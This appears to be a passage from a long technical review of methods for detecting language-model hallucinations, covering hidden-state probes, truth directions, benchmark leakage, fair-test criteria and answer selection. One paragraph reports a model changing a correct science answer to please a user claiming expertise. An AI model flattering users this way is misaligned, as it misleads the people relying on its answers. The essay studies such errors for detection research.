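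| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Output confidence and popularity were useless for detecting associated errors, and the best probe was only moderately better. On Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. Sampling five answers and measuring their agreement did no better than the best probe, scoring 0.84 and 0.62 on Llama. Like Chen and colleagues' method, sampling misses a wrong answer that the model repeats.

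### Training the model to refuse

If associated errors and correct answers have similar hidden states, it should be hard to train a model to refuse one and not the other. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When the model was instead trained to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

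Associated errors are concentrated on popular subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by average monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, the model gave 5% correct answers, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. The researchers expect associated errors to matter a great deal in practice because people mostly ask about well-known subjects, but even in the most popular group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common.

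We can combine these figures to estimate the effect of refusal training, assuming that refusal rates are the same at every level of popularity. Out of 100 questions about popular people, the original model gets 52 right and 48 wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it would refuse about 47, including 15 it would have got right. Its wrong answers would fall from 48 to 16, and ten of those 16 would be associated errors, which are the hardest to detect.

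### How much depends on the split

Cheang and colleagues' conclusion depends on how they divided the errors. They set the threshold at the average divergence of correct answers, so a large share of correct answers must fall below it and would have been called unassociated had they been wrong. The rule therefore puts errors that depend on the name slightly less than the average correct answer does in the same group as pure guesses. There are probably few errors near the boundary, since detectors separate the unassociated group from correct answers so well. A lower threshold would still move some errors into the associated group, and would probably raise the detectors' scores on it.

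Part of the result also follows inevitably from how the researchers split the errors. They selected associated errors because these depend on attention to the name as much as correct answers do, so a detector that reads this attention can hardly be expected to tell the two apart. They acknowledge this and point out that disrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token also affects both groups strongly. But these states are earlier and later stages of the same flow of information, so the checks are not fully independent. The probe on the last token is better evidence, because it could use any other sign of an error in 4,096 numbers and still reached only 0.69.

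An answer can depend on the name without coming from a stored association. A model that knows nothing about someone can still guess that their father has the same surname, and that guess would change a great deal if the name were hidden. But if many associated errors were guesses like this, they should be at least as common for obscure people as for famous ones. Instead, they made up 1% of answers about the least popular people and 14% of answers about the most popular, which fits Cheang and colleagues' explanation better.

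An AUROC of 0.69 is low but above chance, and output confidence scored 0.49 on the same errors. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether a retrieved answer is right. The probe might have scored higher at another layer. Cheang and colleagues used the last token's activations from the last layer, and the last layer did worse than middle layers in Lee and colleagues' tests.

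The evidence covers two base models with 7 and 8 billion weights, four kinds of fact about people, and answers of a few words. It doesn't cover the Obama example, because none of the prompts asked for a place of birth. A larger model stores more facts, so it should make fewer guesses about unfamiliar people, and associated errors might make up a larger share of the remaining errors, but results from these two models can't confirm this.

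### The case for a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) presents evidence that models represent truth itself. The researchers ran Llama 2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". A probe trained on comparisons between numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. These two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that some are true and some are false.

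*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether a classifier that sees only the wording can do the same. It scored 0.49 on this transfer, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 0.97. The probes did not always transfer, though. When trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" ones, the probe for the 13-billion-weight model scored 0.07 and the one for the 70-billion-weight model scored 0.55. The smaller model's probe had learned something that reverses when the comparison does.

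Before Cheang and colleagues made a similar argument, Marks and Tegmark had considered whether a probe might detect "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, instead of truth. Negation can separate the two. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same closely associated pair as the true statement, but it is false. Negation can also separate truth from how probable a text is. For negated statements about cities, the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of −0.63 with its truth, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in". Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of these statements, so their truth probes must have been using something other than probability.

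Marks and Tegmark also changed the hidden states directly. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model example statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement to label. When the new statement was false, they added the truth direction to its hidden states. With a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations, this moved the model's answer 85% of the way from its usual answer for false statements to its usual answer for true ones. Subtracting the direction from the hidden states of true statements moved the answer 97% of the way towards false. But a direction learned from probable and improbable text was also fairly effective, at 70% and 54% respectively, although it was poor at classifying statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark say they can't explain this, and the result weakens the case that the intervention acts on truth specifically.

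*Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, explains why classifiers trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. It models the hidden state of a statement as

*h* ≈ μ + τ*t*G + τ*p* *t*P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *t*G is a general truth direction. The other vector, *t*P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones, which is how "close association" should behave.

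A classifier trained on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction *t*G + *t*P, because that is what separates true from false when *p* is 1. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along *t*G − *t*P. The classifier's ability to separate them therefore depends on

(*t*G + *t*P)·(*t*G − *t*P) = |*t*G|² − |*t*P|².

If the two vectors have the same length, this is zero and the classifier performs at chance. If *t*P is longer, the classifier ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. In Llama 3 8B, *t*G alone then distinguished true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98.

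Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and their results fit this formula. At layer 7, *t*P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and *t*G for about 0.1. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, *t*G became dominant and the probes also worked on negated statements. So the early layers seem to represent whether Paris and France belong together, and later ones whether the whole sentence is true.

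This is good evidence that a model reading a finished statement computes more than an association. It doesn't refute Cheang and colleagues, because the two groups tested different situations. Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth the models were very likely to know, so the models could compare each statement with a correct fact in their weights. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the model was about to write its own answer, and the relevant errors were those where it had retrieved the wrong information. If the weights link Obama's birth to Chicago, the answer "Chicago" will match them, and the comparison will miss the error. Marks and Tegmark note that they can't distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed". A second model that has the right fact could still flag the error by reading the answer, which is one reason detectors that read another model's text can work.

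The truth direction also has limits when the model has the facts. Poulis and colleagues found that it was reliable mainly for statements that could be judged by recalling one or two facts, and that it failed when judging them required counting cities or multi-step arithmetic. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested ten models, argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

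*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether there is one truth direction or many. The researchers trained a separate probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five types of true and false statements (definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical), and each probe worked well on the other four types. But the probes could barely detect when the model changed its answer to a science question to please a user who claimed to be an expert and had suggested a different answer, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types together, including this one, did well on all of them. A general truth direction therefore seems to exist, but Ying and colleagues found it only by training on examples of each type of falsehood, which a developer can't do for a type of error that nobody has yet collected.

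## Whether the reported scores survive fair tests

Papers report very different scores for what looks like the same probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aizierjiang Aiersilan, June 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while *PARALLAX* (Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu, May 2026) reports AUROCs close to 0.5 for most detectors. Both papers test a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with TruthfulQA. Aiersilan's scored 0.914, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's scored 0.656. On HaluEval, whose questions come with a passage to answer from, Aiersilan's probe scored 0.998 on the same model, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's scored 0.54 on the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

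### How a paired test can give away the label

Aiersilan used paired tests with 400 items per dataset, 80 of them in the test set. Such tests need true and false answers that match in style. HaluEval's may not, because ChatGPT wrote the false ones on request (*HaluEval*, 2023). If these tend to be longer than the reference answers or phrased differently, a probe can score well by recognising the style.

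One of Aiersilan's results may reflect answer length. In the model's first layer, a measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention separated true from false HaluEval answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer, and the signal did not carry over to datasets without a passage. But the first layer has done very little processing, and a longer answer would also spread attention over more words. Aiersilan reports no check on answer length.

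Two other choices probably raised the scores. Aiersilan built one dataset from 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets. It has 200 true items, so each fact appears two or three times on average, and a random split puts the same fact in both the training and the test set. That may be why the probes score almost exactly 1.00 on it. Aiersilan also reports the best of about 30 layers for each dataset, based on only 80 test answers. Choosing the layer this way probably had a small effect. Lee and colleagues found that it inflated their own paired-test scores by at most 0.010, though they had at least ten times as many examples.

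Paired tests also put some detectors at a disadvantage. INSIDE and similar methods never use the supplied answer, so apart from sampling noise they score a question the same whether that answer is true or false. If each question appears once with each label, their AUROC has to be close to 0.5. No sampling method exceeded 0.541 in Aiersilan's tests, which Aiersilan attributes to the test design.

### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

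To find out how much of the reported progress comes from such flaws, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven more models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Six of the methods were their own. The main one is a probe called DRIFT, unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name. It averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each of four layers, takes the differences between pairs of layers, and fits a logistic regression to them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the regression has 49,164 inputs.

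The datasets fall into two groups. In HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, the text the model reads already contains the dataset's own answers. In RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model wrote the answers freely and they were labelled afterwards. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B and a text-only control.

| Dataset | Text-only control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | INSIDE |
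|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Their best evidence for leakage is that DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the dataset's answers but 0.62 in a second run, when the model wrote its own. HaluEval can be used without showing the model its planted answers. *CHORD* (2026), for example, gives the model only the passage and the question, then uses the false answer to help mark what the model wrote.

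The tables in *PARALLAX* disagree with one another, so its numbers call for some caution. For example, DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a table of checks on high scores.

### What the text-only control can prove

The control compares the words of two answers. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words (a scheme called TF-IDF), and computes

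score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer)).

The cosine is 1 if the two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. With plain counts, "Pierre Curie" and "Marie Curie" share one word out of two, so the score is 0.5.

The score of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that its true and false answers differ in wording, so a probe could separate them without any knowledge of the facts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu go further and attribute a detector's result to wording if the detector scores no more than 0.05 above the control. The control can't establish that, because it uses the reference answer, which a detector in real use doesn't have. A high score for the control doesn't mean that someone who saw only one answer could tell from its wording whether it was false. The formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, and the paper doesn't explain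 how those numbers rank individual answers.

In the table, probes also often seem to miss what the control measures. On the legal questions the control scored 0.89, but SAPLMA and DRIFT scored 0.48 and 0.53. If the wording gave the label away in a form that probes could use, they should have scored much higher.

A better control is a classifier trained on the answer text alone, with the same labels and the same split as the probe. Azaria and Mitchell did something close to this by training their classifier on BERT's sentence vectors. *Structured but Silent* (2026) studies a different problem, predicting which capabilities a user's request calls for, and compares probes with several text classifiers on 220 requests written with misleading surface cues. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate and the stronger text classifiers about 62%, so wording alone can't explain the probes' results.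 A hallucination test could use similarly misleading examples, with true answers that sound invented and false ones that sound like reference answers.

### Results on freely written answers

On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. Joining the hidden states of DRIFT's layers without subtracting them did just as well, so the subtraction did not improve the scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the methods that train without truth labels as near chance, though several of them scored 0.62 to 0.67 on HaluBench, which is weak but better than chance.

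An automated judge produced HaluBench's labels, so a probe trained on them may partly learn what that judge tends to reject. The probe may also benefit from wording, since the text-only control scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main table, although a figure in the same paper shows about 0.50 for freely written answers.

On RAGTruth, all but two of the scores in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's table fall between 0.43 and 0.57. Guessing would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55 on their sample of 500 answers. The two exceptions are 0.39 and 0.78, and the 0.78 came from a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The paper doesn't discuss the 0.78, but it reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and calls the dataset unsolved for detectors that read hidden states.

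The conclusion that RAGTruth is unsolved is too strong. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on it with a linear probe, and they list four earlier methods based on hidden states or other internal signals with published scores of 0.80 to 0.86. Their results most likely differ from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's because they had more training data. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe overfitted at first even with 15,090 labelled answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had at most 400, with up to 49,164 inputs per answer.

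Some evidence points the other way. Itkin trained linear probes to label individual words from the hidden states of the models that wrote RAGTruth's answers, and they scored only 0.54 to 0.57. Features from the text scored 0.77 to 0.83. When Itkin tried each of the 32 layers separately, the best reached 0.53. Itkin concludes that the model does not "know" it is hallucinating. Finding the wrong words is also harder than judging a whole answer, which may account for part of the gap.

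Neither dataset quite tests whether a model's hidden states reveal its own mistakes. Six models from 2023 wrote the RAGTruth answers, and none of them is among the twelve in *PARALLAX*, so Llama-3.3-70B must have read answers it did not write. The same is probably true of HaluBench, which has exactly 250 passing and 250 failing answers whichever model is tested. That would also explain why the sampling methods did poorly, since the variation in Llama's own answers is weak evidence of whether another model's answer is right.

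These methods do better on a model's own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several of them on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to three sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Semantic entropy averaged 0.76, and INSIDE's score averaged 0.69.

The same paper shows how much the choice of labels matters. Three people marked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which word overlap with the reference and the judge disagreed. They agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels from word overlap and 74% of those from the judge. Switching from word overlap to the judge lowered the score of INSIDE's method on Mistral-7B's answers to one question set from 0.87 to 0.67, and that of output confidence from 0.85 to 0.58. But it raised semantic entropy's score on Llama's trivia answers from 0.77 to 0.83. Simple statistics of answer length often did as well as semantic entropy, so any test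 should report what length alone can achieve.

### The case for paired tests

Researchers choose paired tests deliberately. Lee and colleagues used them to study the geometry of the signal. When a model writes its own answers, the correct and false ones can differ in many ways unrelated to truth, and supplying the answers removes most of these differences.

They also checked whether their probes relied on answer length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.511 on FaithDial, another dialogue dataset, while their probes averaged 0.95. Statistically removing the effect of length changed the probes' scores by at most 0.003, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length was more predictive on RAGTruth, where it had an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only answers of similar length, their best probe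 fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

Length therefore does not explain the scores in either study. Other features of the text still could, because Lee and colleagues did not train a classifier on the wording. The paired-test direction also failed on Qwen2.5-7B's own answers, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such a probe. In that pilot, with 817 answers, it was almost at right angles to the direction that separated the model's correct and false answers (cosine −0.095).

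### Whether a probe adds anything to output confidence

*PARALLAX* can't settle whether a probe beats output confidence, because it measures the probability a model gives to answers it didn't write, which differs from its confidence in its own answers. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion weights on answers they wrote themselves, focusing on their confident mistakes.

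The questions came from FinQA, a dataset in which financial analysts ask for figures that must be calculated from company filings. Each model answered about 6,100 questions, reasoning step by step before giving a number. A program marked the number correct if it was within 2% of the right one, allowing for differences in format such as percentages versus decimals. A second model re-marked 120 answers and agreed with the program on a little over 90% of them. Because the answers are numbers and a program marks them, writing style cannot reveal the label.

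Wang then had each model answer the same question eight more times, and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states averaged over the answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, which Wang had fixed in advance. It competed with the probabilities of the answer's tokens and with the model's own verdict when asked whether the answer was true. Wang also trained a classifier to combine these output signals, using the same labels as the probe. These are the AUROCs among confident answers:

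| Model | Best output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe's lead over the best output signal is 0.13 to 0.15, and the 95% interval excludes zero for every model. Wang selected answers that the model kept repeating, which almost guarantees that output signals will be weak. Over all answers, the probe's lead over the combined output signals is only 0.02 to 0.08. On TAT-QA, a second financial dataset, the probe and the combined signals were level over all answers, and the confident, repeated answers included too few errors (44 to 74) to show which was better.

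The probe that reads only the question achieves most of the score. Adding the answer raises it by about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama, so much of the signal reflects how likely the model is to get a given question wrong. The probe was especially useful when a model had found the right figures in the filing but miscalculated or got the sign wrong. It scored 0.70 to 0.81 on these errors, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the combined output signals.

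Wang's most useful control is a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. This copy has learned nothing, but it still turns different texts into different vectors, so a probe on it can pick up surface features. In a pilot with 800 questions, that probe scored 0.625. Wang therefore argues that probe scores should be compared with about 0.63 rather than 0.5. By that standard, the probe on Llama's confident answers scores only about 0.08 above the baseline.

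If staff can review one answer in five, reviewing those the probe scores as most suspect catches 45% of all errors with Qwen3-8B, compared with 37% when selecting by the model's own verdict and 20% when selecting at random. With Llama, selecting by the probe or by the combined output signals catches 38% either way. Llama gave the same answer every time on only 36% of questions, compared with 82% for Qwen, so its output signals are more informative.

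The advantage usually disappears when the dataset changes. When a probe was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its score fell by 0.07 to 0.16 and was usually lower than that of the output signals. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes also transferred poorly, and Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported similar results for other detectors in 2025.

### Whether detection is possible in principle

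All the detectors that did well in these tests had learned from labelled errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why such labels matter. It describes a game with a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. One of them is the real world, but the detector doesn't know which. An adversary shows the detector true statements from the real world one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, so that every true statement eventually appears. At each step the detector may ask whether a given statement holds in a given world and whether the language model would produce it. The detector then guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

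Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed in this game exactly when a learner could work out which world is real from the same true statements. E. Mark Gold posed this learning problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it can be solved only for quite restricted lists of worlds.

For example, suppose the statements are "the series has an episode 1", "the series has an episode 2" and so on. In some worlds the series stops after some number of episodes, and in one world it never ends. The model claims that every episode exists, so it hallucinates in every world except the endless one.

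The adversary repeats "the series has an episode 1" until the detector accuses the model. It has to do so eventually, because the list so far fits a series with one episode. The adversary then repeats the statement about episode 2 until the detector accuses the model again, and continues in this way through every episode. The completed list describes the endless series, so the model was right all along, yet the detector never stopped accusing it. (The paper's own example doesn't work. There, world *i* contains the multiples of *i*, and the learner can identify the world from the smallest number on the list.)

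Now suppose the detector receives every statement, true and false, each correctly labelled. It can wait to flag the model as hallucinating until it receives a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If the model hallucinates, such a statement will eventually appear, and the detector will be right from then on. If the model doesn't hallucinate, the detector will never flag it. This works for every list of worlds.

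The positive result is weaker than it sounds, because the detector only has to wait until someone labels the error. The theorem sets no limit on how long that takes and assumes that every label is correct. A real probe has to recognise errors that nobody has labelled. The negative result is also limited, because the detector in the game can check what the model would say but can't see its hidden states or how often it gives each answer. Methods such as contrast-consistent search and semantic entropy use this kind of information, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. It does show that true statements alone are not enough to detect hallucinations, however many a detector sees.

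### What a fair test must include

A test that is meant to predict how well a detector will work in use needs at least the following:

1. **Answers from the model under test.** If the detector reads another model's text, the researchers should say so, because that is a different task.
2. **Labels checked against people.** A mechanical check is better where the answers allow it. Refusals need their own category.
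3. **Controls that know nothing about the facts.** These are a classifier trained on the answer's wording, answer length, and a probe on a model with random weights.
4. **Output confidence as a competitor.** It should get the same labels as the probe, as in Wang's combined classifier, since otherwise the probe may win only because it had training.
5. **A clean split.** Questions about the same fact or document belong on the same side. Wang measured the gain from ignoring this as up to 0.03. The choice of layer must not use the test answers.
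6. **Results at realistic error rates.** Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on all of RAGTruth's test answers, 35% of which contain a hallucination. On the answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where the rate is about 10%, it fell to 0.40 at the same threshold.
7. **A dataset the detector has not trained on.** Users will ask about things that the training data did not cover.

Wang's study comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it has no classifier trained on the wording of the answers, it covers only numerical questions, and its largest model has 9 billion parameters.

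## Whether the model already holds the right answer

A detector that labels an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, enough at best to halve a list of possible answers. Picking one answer from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits (log₂ 1,000). The label "wrong" rules out one candidate and leaves 999. Even if a perfect detector flags a false birthday, the model still has almost as many dates to choose from as before.

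If a detector flags an answer as wrong, the information needed to correct it has to come from the model's other hidden states, from further answers by the same model, or from an outside source. The exception is a question with only two possible answers, where ruling out one leaves the other.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from given premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 items, half of which were invalid. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap favoured "yes" on every item but was generally larger on the valid ones. Fitting a threshold for how large the gap must be to count as a yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter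 version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 above that of the output scores, so almost all of the knowledge could be read from the output probabilities.

On a multiple-choice question, a probe has to identify the right option, not just judge whether one answer is true. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one linear probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the right option was consistently more accurate than the model's own choices. With four options, such a probe can supply up to two bits of information about which one is right. But the prompt already lists those options, whereas for an open question the model has to produce the candidates itself.

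### Choosing among thirty answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether a probe can pick the right answer from a model's own attempts. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The models answered in free text, and a language model then located the words that stated the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

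Probes worked best on the tokens of the exact answer. On trivia with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last of these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the response. On mathematics, the three scores were 0.92, 0.72 and 0.74. The advantage was small for the instruction-tuned Llama on trivia (0.83, compared with 0.81 at the end of the response). The signal was already strong just after the question, weakened as the model generated its response, and peaked at the answer. The early signal is the same whichever answer follows, so only what the later peak adds can help a probe choose between two answers to the same question.

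The probes transferred poorly between datasets. Orgad and colleagues measured transfer as the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, which can't fall below 0.5 and gives a perfect score to a probe that ranks everything backwards. Even by this generous measure, probes rarely beat the model's output confidence on the answer words. They transferred better between datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

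Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. For each question, they picked the answer with the best probe score. The table shows Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy with three ways of answering.

| The 30 answers | Single most likely answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time, but not always | 88% | 99% | 89% |
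| The same wrong answer at least half the time, right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| Right and wrong about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| Refusals at least half the time | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Never right | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

The gains are largest where the model shows no preference for the right answer. Asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct. (The paper's discussion credits one of the large gains to questions where the right answer never appears, but its tables show that the gain is on those where it appears at least once.)

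These rows overstate what a probe would achieve in use, because sorting questions into them requires knowing the right answers. In the second row, the most frequent answer is wrong by definition, so voting always scores zero. A working system would have to use one method on every question, and the probe scores ten points lower than voting on questions that the model usually gets right. Across all the trivia questions, the probe scored four points higher than voting with Mistral-7B-Instruct and two points higher with the instruction-tuned Llama. It tied with voting on the base Llama and scored three points lower on the base Mistral. Orgad and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a way of reducing errors.

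### Right answers that a model almost never writes

Thirty samples may be too few to bring up an answer the model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answer about 1,700 questions 1,000 times. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. If no sample matched the dataset's answer, the researchers added that answer to the list.

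They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers:

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher *K* than any score computed from its output probabilities. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state of the question and answer together. The three external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

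One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
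| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The probability of the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight, so *K* is 0.375, 0.625 and 1 respectively. The probe scored every answer below 0.5, so with the usual threshold it would have flagged the two right answers as wrong too. It could still pick out a right answer, because choosing depends only on the order of the scores.

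The probe had a higher *K* than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score in relative terms (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the external scores had no training.

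For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. That share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. These cases are the strongest evidence that a model can store a fact and still be practically unable to state it. But for about five out of six of the questions with no right sample, the probe did not rank the right answer first.

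Part of the 9% may come from the form of the answers. The right answers in the probe's training set all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling with extra randomness. The probe could therefore have partly learned to recognize the style of database entries, and the right answers that the researchers added were also database entries. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would show how much this matters.

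Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000. These are the average accuracies over the three models:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Answer with the best probe score | 23.7% |
| Best probe score, with the right answer added to the list | 32.0% |
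| A perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing a right answer whenever one appeared among the 1,000 samples per question would add 23 points to the model's ordinary accuracy. Choosing with the probe added 2.5 points. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right samples the probe missed were lucky guesses, since a model that samples 1,000 names will sometimes produce the right one without having stored the fact.

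### Why a good detector can be a poor selector

Suppose a probe gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.2. Its AUROC over all the answers could be high, but it would be useless for choosing among answers to the same question.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, using four sets of factual questions. When only answers to the same question were compared, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Over all the answers, it was higher on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.24. Choosing the answer with the best probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most frequent one. The probe reads the token just before the answer, and it might have done better on the answer words, where Orgad and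 colleagues found the strongest signal.

A probe that chooses well may be relying on visible features of the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe choosing among four sampled answers was right on 34 of 39 questions, where a random choice would be right on 23. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, was right on 35. When all four answers to each question were complete, the probe was right on 27 of 32 and the surface selector on 24, a difference too small to show whether the probe used more than surface features. Villuri and colleagues found the same problem when they asked models to write conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, including length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

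Selection from hidden states has worked better on reasoning problems, perhaps because a long solution has more places for a mistake to show than a name or a date does. *CLUE* (2025) scores 64 solutions to each problem by distances between hidden states, keeps the 16 best and takes the most frequent answer among them. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, this solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A vote among all 64 solutions solved 17 (56.7%), a difference of only four problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was three points with a different model.

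### Flagging an answer and trying again

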